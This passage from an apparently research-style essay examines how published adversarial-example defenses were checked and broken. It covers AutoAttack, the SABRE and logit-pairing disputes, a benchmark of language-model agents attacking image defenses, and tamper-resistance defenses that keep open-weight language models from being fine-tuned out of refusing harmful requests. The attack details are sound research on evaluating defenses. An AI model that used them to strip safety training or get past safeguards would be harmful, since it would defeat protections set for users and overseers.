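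Another test is to let the attack make much larger changes than the threat model allows. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack may change each by up to 0.5. It can then turn every image into the same gray square, and the model can give that square only one label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a successful attack leaves at most 10% of the images correctly classified. If the model still classifies 30% correctly, the attack has missed changes that would cause errors.

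Tramèr and colleagues found this sign in the original evaluation of the generative classifiers, where the attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even with changes of 0.5 on MNIST or 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Reaching zero is an easy test, and an attack that passes it may still miss many of the small changes that the claim is about.

The checker can also compare a black-box attack with the white-box attacks, which use more information about the model and so should do at least as well. On the DenseNet-121, the black-box Square Attack left 20.44% robust accuracy, while the best of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks left 32.34%, so the gradient attacks clearly failed on many images where a successful attack was possible.

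If a black-box attack does at least as well as the white-box attacks, the white-box attacks are weak, but the model may still be robust. On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, the black-box Square Attack did at least as well as each gradient attack. It reduced the accuracy of a model by Madry and colleagues to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. The model's paper had claimed 89.62%, only about one point too high.

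### Running AutoAttack

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, which removes most disputes over whether the checker tuned the attack properly. In the standard version, the three gradient attacks together take up to 1,900 steps per image, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so a weak model takes less time to test than a strong one.

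The results for the k-Winners-Take-All model show why the set contains different kinds of attack. The figures come from Croce and Hein, except the last, which Croce and colleagues measured for RobustBench.

| Test of the DenseNet-121 | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| Evaluation in the original paper | 52.4% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
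| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 runs | 7.40% |

FAB didn't succeed on any image, so a paper that relied on it alone could have reported that the defense stopped every attempt. AutoAttack as a whole came within about 11 points of the lowest figure, 7.40%. That was enough to refute the claim, but it still made the model look more than twice as robust as it was. More runs might lower the 7.40% further.

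RobustBench's maintainers based an automatic warning on this case. AutoAttack first runs its three gradient attacks and records the remaining robust accuracy. It then runs Square Attack on the images the model still classifies correctly. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000), the program warns that the result may be unreliable and that an adaptive attack may be needed. Square Attack fooled the k-Winners-Take-All model on over 1,000 additional images, and that model was the only leaderboard entry with this warning when Croce and colleagues described the warning.

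However, if a defense obstructs both the gradient attacks and a single run of Square Attack, their results may agree and the program will print no warning. AutoAttack has separate warnings for models that make random choices, have zero gradients or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. The standard attacks are often too weak for such models. For models that make random choices, AutoAttack has a version that averages 20 gradient calculations at each step.

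If AutoAttack finishes without a warning and its result agrees with the paper, that is fairly good evidence that the reported robust accuracy is close for a model that uses ordinary adversarial training. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's 2021 snapshot, an additional attack by the models' own authors lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Qin and colleagues attacked their model with 180 restarts and got 52.81%, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84%.

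Some general attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose the attack's steps. Combined with better starting points, this attack lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 12 defended models they studied.

### Designing an adaptive attack

Designing an adaptive attack is the slow part of the work, because the checker has to read the defense code closely.

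Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the ResNet-18 version of k-Winners-Take-All with 400 steps of projected gradient descent instead of the original paper's 40. The model's error rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to succeed by luck. They plotted the error around individual images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, which suggested that an attack should account for the model's behavior over a wider area. Their final attack reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had gone through adversarial training, and they concluded that adding k-Winners-Take-All had made that training less effective.

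Some defenses reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them. AutoAttack looks only for wrong labels, so AutoAttack alone can't test the rejection step. The Odds are Odd presents one such defense and claims that it detects 71.4% of adversarial examples. The detector relied on oddities that standard attacks produce, such as unusually high confidence in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples without these oddities. The classifier mislabeled all of them, and the detector caught none.

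A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove the claim, but it is more informative when the checker reports which weaknesses they suspected and how long each attempt took. A week of varied attacks by an experienced team is better evidence than an afternoon with one idea. A successful attack refutes the claim about this model, but it doesn't show that the underlying technique is useless, and Tramèr and colleagues explicitly avoid that conclusion. Someone might still find a version that works, but they would need a much stronger evaluation to show it.

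### Contacting the authors and publishing the attack

The checker should contact the authors before publishing, because they are most likely to notice a wrong checkpoint or a missing processing step. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defenses, wrote to each defense's authors, and offered to share code or adversarial examples. For 12 defenses, the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining defense's authors did not answer the first message. A missing reply doesn't mean the authors accept the result, since they may have changed jobs. Their agreement isn't necessary if anyone can run the attack.

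The checker should publish the attack code and the altered images, along with the commit and hash of the model. If the authors dispute the result, readers can use the hash to verify that the checker tested the right file and the images to verify that the attack stayed within the threat model.

Failed attacks are worth publishing too. Tramèr and colleagues complain that attack papers usually present only the final, successful method, so readers learn little about how to find one for a new defense. They suspect this is one reason authors reuse an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

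Researchers have little professional incentive to check a single defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, observe that the academic community doesn't usually regard breaking one defense as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses at once. A claim in an obscure paper may therefore go unchecked for years, even if its files are easy to download.

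### The AutoAttack survey of 2020

Croce and Hein's survey shows how much checkers could learn from a standard test without adapting it to each defense. It covered over 50 models from 35 papers, mostly from leading conferences in 2018 to 2020. The main group had 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image. Thirteen of these scored more than ten percentage points below their reported robust accuracy, including eight that scored more than 30 points below it.

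The survey also included nine evaluations of models with random components, and seven of the results fell by more than ten points. Six of the nine evaluations cover a single model, because Croce and Hein tested three versions of it under two limits each.

The survey depended heavily on public checkpoints. Counting the entries in Croce and Hein's tables of model sources gives this breakdown for the 49 models:

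| Source of the model | Models | Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | 42 | 11 |
| Sent by the authors | 4 | 0 |
| Retrained from the authors' code | 3 | 2 |

The groups differ too much in size to show whether authors who publish their models make weaker claims. Both retrained models with large drops ended up with almost no robustness. One fell from a reported 64.25% to zero, and the other from 15.5% to 0.26%. The first drop is too large to blame on the retraining.

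Croce and Hein could test only what they could obtain, so 42 out of 49 is not an estimate of how often researchers release their models. They mention that several authors did not reply or could not provide a model or even code, so it is unknown how those defenses would have done.

The large drops also show how a single attack can mislead authors. One model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, which uses the usual measure of error, but none under APGD-DLR, which uses a different one. The paper had reported 31.4%. For most of the other models, the claim was a few points too high, and the model remained considerably more robust than an undefended network.

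These figures describe defenses from before AutoAttack existed. Authors can now run it before submitting a paper, which should make such easy refutations less common. Croce and Hein stopped updating their own CIFAR lists in September 2021 and referred readers to RobustBench. The survey is now better evidence of what happens when authors choose their own tests than of how many new claims are wrong.

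### How much language-model agents can do

When Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, they were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. A language-model agent can read code and write, run and revise an attack, so it might be able to do some of the adapting.

AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues released in March 2025, tests this ability on 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 are real research code that the team managed to run, from 46 papers. The other 24, from a self-study course, are simplified versions of published defenses, written to be easy to analyze. For each defense, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its ordinary accuracy.

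General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that divides the work into four stages, and tried it with several language models:

| Language model | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 13% or 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

The paper gives both figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defenses, and the underlying counts also differ (six in one place, nine in another). Either way, the model that did best on the tidy exercises was much worse at attacking real code, so its exercise score was a poor guide to its practical usefulness.

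To break a defense, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to complete four stages, which were to turn the defense into a function that takes an image and returns scores, make that function usable for gradient calculations, carry out a one-step attack and extend the attack to many steps. Of the 51 real defenses, it completed the first stage for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so most of its failures came before it had attacked anything. No language model broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that this old version doesn't have. A simple script in each release that returns the defended model's scores would have saved both human checkers and agents some of this work.

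Running the agents cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the language model. At that price, someone could try an agent on every new defense and save human effort for those it fails to break. But a failed attempt would be very weak evidence of robustness, because the agents often failed to get the code into a usable form.

Meeting the benchmark's success criterion is also different from disproving the paper's claim. Croce and Hein reduced the robust accuracy of another model by Pang and colleagues from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. AutoAdvExBench would count this attack as a failure because 43.48% is still more than half of the model's ordinary accuracy of 80.89%, even though the claim was more than 11 points too high. An attack can also count as a success when the paper never claimed that the model would keep half of its accuracy. Carlini and colleagues caution that they simplified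 some defenses and may have chosen poor settings, so a success on the benchmark doesn't definitively break the published defense. The language models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defenses in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much.

The agents' success rates date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Carlini and colleagues noted that agents' accuracy on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Better agents would make released files more useful, since more people could use them to attack the defenses.

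## Defenses broken through their released code or weights

Researchers were breaking defenses through released files long before agents could help them. A recent, well-documented case is SABRE, an image defense that Diallo and Patras (2024) presented in *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. SABRE filters an image to remove adversarial noise, then reconstructs it before it reaches the classifier.

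Carlini (2024) reduced the defense's robust accuracy to zero in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Nicholas Carlini, who by his own count has broken over 30 published defenses, also described his exchanges with the defense's authors in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). The authors' replies below come from his account, and he was a party to the dispute.

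### What the SABRE paper revealed

A careful reader could tell from the SABRE paper alone that its evaluation was flawed. One plot shows SABRE with more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker may change each pixel value by 0.5. An attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same gray square, so no model can keep more than about 10% accuracy.

The paper also reports 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker is always free to leave an image alone, so the set of allowed changes, Δ, includes no change at all. It follows that

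$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\le\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\{\,i : f(x_i)=y_i\,\}\Bigr|$$

The right-hand side is ordinary accuracy, so SABRE's robust accuracy could not have been above 83%.

The authors replied that SABRE removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that returning the original image would then be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. He is right, because although filtering may well help a classifier with noisy images, an evaluation that reports the worst allowed change cannot give an accuracy 11 points higher than the accuracy with no change.

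These figures show that the attacks failed, but they don't measure how robust SABRE was. Its true robustness could have been anywhere between zero and the published curve, and finding it required the repository.

### What the SABRE code revealed

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, computes the gradient as if a cleaning step left the image unchanged. SABRE's evaluation code applied BPDA to the filtering step, which already had a usable gradient. The approximation was worse than that gradient, so the attack searched in poor directions. Carlini removed BPDA from the one line that applied it, kept the rest of the original attack, and reports that robust accuracy fell to 0%.

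Carlini told the authors, who said that their first release had been incomplete and published a new version. It contained an extra step that rounds each pixel value. The number of decimal places depends on a setting called eps, which normally means the limit on how much each pixel value can change. Carlini prints the line of code, so a reader can work out what the step does. With a limit of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, the formula gives zero decimal places, so every pixel becomes fully black or fully white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so the rounding erases most changes of 0.3. With the 8/255 limit common for CIFAR-10, the formula gives one decimal place. Pixels in color photographs take values across the whole range, and rounding to tenths can turn a change of 0.03 into a change of 0.1.

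A slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so rounding leaves a gradient attack with little usable gradient. This time the attack needed BPDA, but the new evaluation code did not apply it to the rounding. Carlini added it, again on one line, and robust accuracy fell to what he calls "below baseline levels". The authors then said this version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

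In late May 2024 the authors sent Carlini further code, which differed from the previous version by about 300 lines. A trained checkpoint also became available only around then, so the earlier attacks had to run on models trained with the authors' code. Carlini disabled one line while computing the attack, and robust accuracy fell back to 0%. The threat model allows this because it doesn't restrict how an attacker finds the altered images, which must still fool the complete model.

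The code was essential to the later rounds of this dispute because the paper did not describe the rounding or the changes that followed. Nobody could have used the paper alone to build the versions the authors were defending.

### Code changed after publication

It is normal for a first release to have something missing, because researchers tidy up their code before they publish it and can easily delete a part that matters. Carlini accepts this but objects that the new version introduced a component the paper never mentions.

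According to him, the authors replied that the rounding wasn't fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. He finds these two positions incompatible. The released defense had no robustness without the rounding, so if the rounding made it robust, the paper should have described it. A robustness claim is about the complete function, so its description should include any detail that decides whether the function has any robustness, even if the scientific idea is sound and the rounding is only a practical detail that makes it work.

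An attack on one version of a defense does not refute claims about the next, so the authors can answer every successful attack with another change. The checker then has to start again, while the published number stays in the conference proceedings. For SABRE, each new attack required changing only one line of code, but Carlini says he emailed the authors six times in six weeks to get the code for their third version and also asked the conference's program chairs for help. He published on May 6, two weeks before the conference, and the code arrived about three weeks later.

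Athalye and colleagues had already considered defenses that change after an evaluation. In their view, an attack is adaptive only if the attacker knows the new version. They compare the last adaptive attack to the final measurement on a test set, which comes after all design decisions. Authors who change a defense in response to an attack should therefore design a new attack on the changed defense themselves. Showing that the old attack now fails is not enough, because they chose the change with that attack in mind.

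When authors change their released code after an attack, a dated copy of the earlier code can show whether the change is a correction or a new defense. If a commit from before the attack contains the missing component and produces the published numbers, the first release was incomplete, as the authors claim. Without such a commit, readers have no reason to think the component was part of the published defense. Authors can avoid this dispute by freezing one version at publication, then naming later versions and reporting their results separately.

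Keeping the old version public also helps people checking the defense. A repository that records each change shows readers that the rounding was added after the first attack. Without that history, someone who downloaded SABRE in June 2024 and ran the attack from March might have concluded that Carlini was wrong.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

The SABRE dispute was about code, while the one over Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) was about which trained model the paper's number described.

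Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed ALP as an addition to adversarial training. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to each possible label. ALP penalizes the model during training if its logits for an image differ from its logits for the attacked copy. For a batch of *m* images *x*ᵢ with attacked copies x̃ᵢ, the training program minimizes

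$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\bigl(f(x_i),f(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)$$

where *J* is the usual error in adversarial training, *f* here gives the logits, *L* measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for their defense on ImageNet under white-box attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Their version of ordinary adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defense reached 1.5%. The attacks ran for at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the model give one particular wrong label. This is harder than causing just any error, so it makes a defense look better.

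The team behind adversarial logit pairing released code and some trained models, and other researchers tested them within months. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the released evaluation code, which ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps by default. When they raised this to 100 steps, accuracy dropped significantly, though they do not give the figure. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The released ImageNet model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, the model's accuracy was 0.1%.

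An undefended network also had roughly zero accuracy at this limit. Engstrom and colleagues found that the attack took more steps on the ALP model because its error varied more unevenly around each image. The training had slowed the attack without making the model more robust, and attacks of 10 or 20 steps stopped too early. Anyone with the release could have found this by increasing the number of steps in the attack settings.

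Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues, who report this reply, add that Kannan's group was investigating those models.

The published details partly support the reply. The 27.9% figure is for an InceptionV3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network. The closest figure in the original paper is 30.2%, for a residual network called ResNet-101. The training may also have differed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested model was trained on clean examples, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining ALP with training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

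If the reply is correct, the 0.6% refutes only a claim about the released model. The 27.9% is then untested, and nobody outside the team could test it. Retraining was a poor alternative in 2018, because the ImageNet training took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. A robustness figure is weak evidence when only the model's authors can attack the model, especially when the official release has almost no robustness.

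Mosbach and colleagues provide some evidence about what the unreleased models might have achieved. They tested another released ALP checkpoint, for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and trained several models themselves. All the attacks in the table are targeted, with changes of up to 16/255.

| Tiny ImageNet model | 10 steps | 400 larger steps | 400 larger steps, 100 starting points |
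|---|---|---|---|
| ALP checkpoint released by Kannan and colleagues | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Retrained on clean and attacked images, no ALP | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Retrained on clean and attacked images, with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |

The combination that Kannan and colleagues recommend kept 13.5% accuracy, about four points more than the same training without ALP. When all the training images were attacked ones, ALP added only 0.2 points. ALP therefore has some value, and the unreleased ImageNet models may have had some real robustness. It was probably much less than 27.9%, since the 10-step attack overstated the robustness of the three models tested here by 13 to 28 points. This is an inference from a smaller dataset and different training runs. With the original checkpoints, researchers could have measured the ImageNet models' robustness directly.

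The two released checkpoints had very different results on short attacks and long ones, which is another reason to release more than one model. If Kannan and colleagues had labeled each file with the result it produced in the paper, neither team of checkers would have had to guess which claim it was testing. Kannan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing as much as they did, and they had also warned in the paper that someone might develop attacks against their defense.

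### Defended language models

When developers publish a language model's weights, anyone can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a defense against this. Its threat model limits the attacker's training, for instance its length or data, rather than how much the attacker can change an input.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that attacks on the weights apply only to open-weight models, because users of a closed model can't reach its weights. A claim of tamper resistance therefore assumes that the attacker has the defended weights. Authors who withhold those weights give checkers less access than their own threat model assumes everyone has.

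*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defense called TAR and concluded that it was the first method to withstand the attacks the team tried in its own red-teaming evaluation. The claim is carefully limited to those attacks, but readers deciding whether to rely on TAR also need to know whether it withstands others.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that developers have few ways to defend open-weight models, while attackers have many ways to undo the models' safety training. It adds that public information does not suggest that the leading open-weight developers test their models rigorously.

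Repeating an experiment can change which defense looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares its own method, BECON, with RepNoise, another defense for open-weight models. In the main experiments, which used one random seed, RepNoise scored better in two setups. When the team reran these setups with two more seeds, BECON scored better each time. Between its best and worst seeds, RepNoise's harmfulness score after the attack nearly tripled in one setup and rose almost fivefold in the other, while BECON's scores barely changed.

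The comparison is weakened because the team reran only the two setups in which its own method had lost, and more seeds might also have changed some of BECON's wins. But RepNoise's scores vary enough to matter for any claim that rests on a single run. If the seed affects the attacker's training, an attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model. The average over seeds then understates the risk, for the same reason that averaging two attacks on images does.

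A common set of tests could make these comparisons easier to run. *TamperBench* (2026) offers one and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defenses. It is similar to AutoAttack for images, although its attacks have more settings to dispute.

### Breaks without a full release

Outsiders can also break a defense without its files. Athalye and colleagues broke seven ICLR 2018 defenses at least in part, and only three of those defenses had complete source code available. For the other four (thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and stochastic activation pruning), they attacked rebuilt copies.

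Some defenses are simple enough that a competent programmer could rebuild them from a paragraph, without the released code. One example among the nine is by Xie and colleagues, who had published their code. It resizes an image to a random size and adds a random border before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

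Another of the nine fell to attackers who paid no attention to it. Ma and colleagues had proposed a way to detect adversarial examples from how close an input lies to its neighbors. Athalye and colleagues made images that fooled the plain classifier with high confidence, and the detector missed them. They needed a working detector to measure this, but not to design the attack. (Ma and colleagues told them that the method was not meant as a defense.)

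Rebuilding worked less well for stochastic activation pruning, or SAP. It randomly switches off some of the signals in each layer of the network, so the attacker faces a slightly different model each time. For a layer with *m* signals, SAP makes *r* random draws and favors the strong signals. A signal that makes up a share *p* of the layer's total strength survives with probability

$$q=1-(1-p)^r$$

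SAP then divides each surviving signal by *q* to make up for the missing ones. The SAP paper recommends as many draws as there are signals, *r* = *m*, and averages the model's output over several runs.

Athalye and colleagues left out the averaging, which made their copy less accurate on ordinary images. They had to double the number of draws to restore the published accuracy of about 83%. In a large layer where all signals are equally strong, so that *p* = 1/*m*, about 63% of the signals survive with *m* draws and about 86% with 2*m*. The copy therefore switched off far fewer signals than the real defense, and Athalye and colleagues reported that their attack had reduced SAP to 0% accuracy.

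Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Guneet Dhillon was the first author of the SAP paper, and Carlini had written the faulty copy of SAP. The 2018 attack failed on a correct version, and SAP kept the accuracy its paper had claimed. A targeted attack succeeded less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

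The two then looked for signs of gradient masking. Images made to fool the undefended network also fooled SAP, with a targeted success rate of 70%, higher than that of attacking SAP directly. They therefore ran the full defense but took the gradients from the undefended network, which lowered SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

The conclusion that SAP was broken was correct, but for two years it rested on an attack that did not work against the actual defense. Dhillon and Carlini state that nobody would have discovered the error if both papers had not released their source code. The copy of SAP used to test the attack matched the original's ordinary accuracy only because it used a different setting, and they say the need for that setting should have been a warning.

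Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods related to ALP that need less computation, but released no models for either. One of them, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits. They reported 86.4% robust accuracy for it on MNIST under a 40-step attack. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own model, which reached only 70.6% under the same attack settings, about 16 points below the published figure. When they attacked it with 200 larger steps and 10,000 random starting points per image, its accuracy fell to 5.0%. This result makes it very doubtful that logit squeezing gives real robustness, but it does not establish what the original model would have scored.

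### Breaks by query and mistakes in attacks

Mosbach and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack is without the weights, using SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, their logit squeezing model kept 27.0% accuracy under the standard 10-step attack, 13.6% under SPSA and 1.7% under their strongest gradient attack. On MNIST, accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA, more than ten times as high as under the best gradient attack. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient attack, which had 100 or 10,000 starting points, while SPSA ran only once per image. Still, someone who could only query the model would have found that the original evaluation was too weak, but not that the defense had almost no robustness.

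Transfer attacks need even less access to the model. Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier ImageNet defense, had a reported accuracy of 66.6% against black-box attackers. In the paper that introduced ALP, Kannan and colleagues made altered images on their ALP model and tried them on that defense, and its accuracy dropped to 47.1%. This attack was also black-box, so the result counts against the original claim. Kannan and colleagues found the images without using the defended model's weights and needed its answers only to measure their success.

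Published attacks need checking for the same reasons as defenses. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines attacks by Zhang and colleagues (2024) on an image defense that combines several versions of its input. The attack code let changes to an image reach as much as 160/255, 20 times the 8/255 limit. When the attacks stayed within the limit, the defense kept some of its robustness. A reader could also have caught this error without the code, by subtracting the original images from the altered ones and checking the largest difference.

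### How necessary the files were

The main cases needed different files, and for some of them the authors had not published any.

| Defense | What the checkers used | What they could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Defense code and evaluation code | Shown from the paper that the evaluation had failed, without measuring the model's robustness |
| ALP on ImageNet | Released checkpoint and the code to run it | Retrained a large model, or tested ALP on a smaller dataset |
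| RepNoise | New runs with different random seeds | Relied on the first seed and missed the variation |
| Logit squeezing | The paper's description | They had no released model, so they trained their own |
| SAP, attack of 2018 | A rebuilt copy, with a mistake in it | Used the authors' code once it was public |
| SAP, correction of 2020 | Source code from both teams | By their own account, they would have missed the mistake |

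Some defenses can therefore be broken without released code or weights. If a paper describes a simple defense completely and the defense fails completely, a copy rebuilt from the paper is usually enough to show the failure. The strongest examples of released code or weights making a difference are SABRE's later versions, which the paper didn't describe, and the correction to SAP.

Famous cases are also a poor guide to how much a release matters, because most of them end with robust accuracy near zero. A drop from 27.9% to 0.6% is convincing even if the attack was run on a copy of the model that differs from the original by several points. But most of the overstated claims in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack survey were wrong by less than ten points, and retraining alone can shift robust accuracy by that much, so the original checkpoint is almost essential for checking them.

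The record of successful attacks is also incomplete. If a defense would have taken weeks to rebuild and nobody tried, it does not appear among the broken ones, and its claim still stands in the literature. Releasing code and weights does not fully solve this, since people have to want to use them. Carlini estimates that hundreds or thousands of researchers could break such defenses, and he has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks one from a leading security conference before he does.

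The evidence suggests that releasing code and weights makes checking a defense more precise and less laborious. Outsiders can often show that an idea for a defense does not work even without a release. But they generally need the original code and checkpoint to show that a paper's own model falls short of its published number, and to find out why.

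## How often defense papers released code and weights, and how often the code runs

Three groups of researchers who wanted the code for their own work have counted released image defenses. Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. needed it to plan attacks, and Carlini et al. needed working programs for AutoAdvExBench, their test of language-model agents.

Other studies cover computer security research more broadly. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, examined machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Most of the figures below from that study come from Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2025), who reused its data in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, collected artifacts from later years of the same conferences. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited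 papers that use language models to reproduce or test known software vulnerabilities.

| Source | Years of the papers | Sample and how it was chosen | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | Every uncertified defense at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness | Complete public source code | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2018–2020 | Defenses picked by hand to show different ideas | Source code, public or on request | 13 of 13 |
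| Carlini and colleagues | About 2015–2025 | Distinct defenses with code, from a search of preprints | Papers whose code ran after a few hours' work | 46 of 211 (22%) |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 2013–2022 | Machine-learning papers at four security conferences | Papers with an artifact | 298 of 744 (40%) |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 2013–2022 | The available artifacts | Artifacts that ran | 44% or 46% |
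| Rani and Rossow | 2023–2025 | Records in an artifact database, same four conferences | Downloadable artifacts containing code | 1,388 of 2,268 (61%) |
| Chen | 2023–2026 | Papers on vulnerability testing with language models | Papers with a reachable artifact | 59 of 104 (57%) |
| Chen | 2023–2026 | 18 of those 59, spread across the years | Artifacts that ran unchanged | 10 of 18 (56%) |

The rows measure different things, so reading them in order of date doesn't give a trend.

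### The counts from 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner selected the nine papers from 2018 by taking every defense at ICLR that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. When they wrote, the papers by Madry et al., Ma et al., Guo et al. and Xie et al. had complete public code, and the other five did not.

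The rule makes this the least selective of the three defense counts, but it covers only nine papers, so one more release would have raised the rate from 44% to 56%. The count was also early. Stochastic activation pruning was not among the four releases it found, but Dhillon and Carlini were able to use its authors' code for their 2020 correction.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied, which they describe as a positive trend. If each defense had a four-in-nine chance of coming with code, all thirteen would have it about once in 38,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

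Different counting methods could explain a good part of the difference, though. The 2020 figure includes code that authors sent on request, which the 2018 figure leaves out. Tramèr and colleagues also picked their sample by hand and didn't mean it to represent the literature, although they don't say that a paper needed available code to be included. And an author may answer an email from well-known attack researchers but ignore one from a student. In Croce and Hein's 2020 survey, several authors did not reply or had no model or code to give.

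### From 1,652 candidate papers to 46

To build AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint site arXiv over ten years. A simple statistical classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning. The language model GPT-4o then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team accepted many false positives at this stage to avoid missing real defenses.

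They next removed every paper without a link to GitHub or another popular code host, and went through the rest by hand. They kept 211 that were certainly defenses, had code available and differed enough from one another. They got the code to run for 46 of these.

Carlini and colleagues narrowed 1,652 papers to 211 by removing those that were not defenses, had no code, or were too similar to a defense already in the set. The 13% that remained is therefore not the share of defense papers that release code. For example, they kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training because, they note, the differences between them matter for training a model but not for attacking it.

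The paper doesn't say how many papers were excluded for each reason, and the release rate depends heavily on those numbers. If 600 of the 1,652 papers were not defenses, 700 of the remaining 1,052 had code, and 489 of those were near-duplicates, then 211 would be left and the release rate would be 67%. If instead only 100 were not defenses, 250 of the remaining 1,552 had code, and 39 of those were near-duplicates, then 211 would still be left, but the release rate would be 16%. The 13% is only a lower bound for the candidate papers, because at least 211 defenses had code and there were at most 1,652 defenses.

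The team got 46 (22%) of the 211 distinct defenses with code to run, but that rate depends on how hard they tried. They gave up on most of the defenses after "a few hours of manual effort", which is a sensible limit with 211 programs to get through. Someone checking a single defense could work on it for a week and might well succeed.

Olszewski and colleagues spent far more effort, over eight person-years by Heye and colleagues' estimate. At 220 working days a year, that is about six days for each of the 298 artifacts, although some of the time must have gone to papers without artifacts. They got 44% or 46% to run. The samples differ, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap, but Heye and colleagues' data also suggest that extra time helps. Only 82 of 311 artifacts (26%) from the Olszewski dataset ran with nothing more than the instructions in their README files.

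The 22% may also be too high for someone working alone. Carlini and colleagues thank many defense authors for helping them implement the defenses correctly. Some implementations in the benchmark came from other researchers, so working code for a paper doesn't always mean that the paper's own release worked.

Carlini and colleagues add that they are not calling the other 165 papers incorrect. In many cases they could not install a compatible set of Python packages. Robust accuracy can't be measured if the program doesn't start, so the claim remains untested. The team did get the 46 defenses to classify images, but that is much easier than reproducing the robustness figures in the papers.

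### Security papers more broadly

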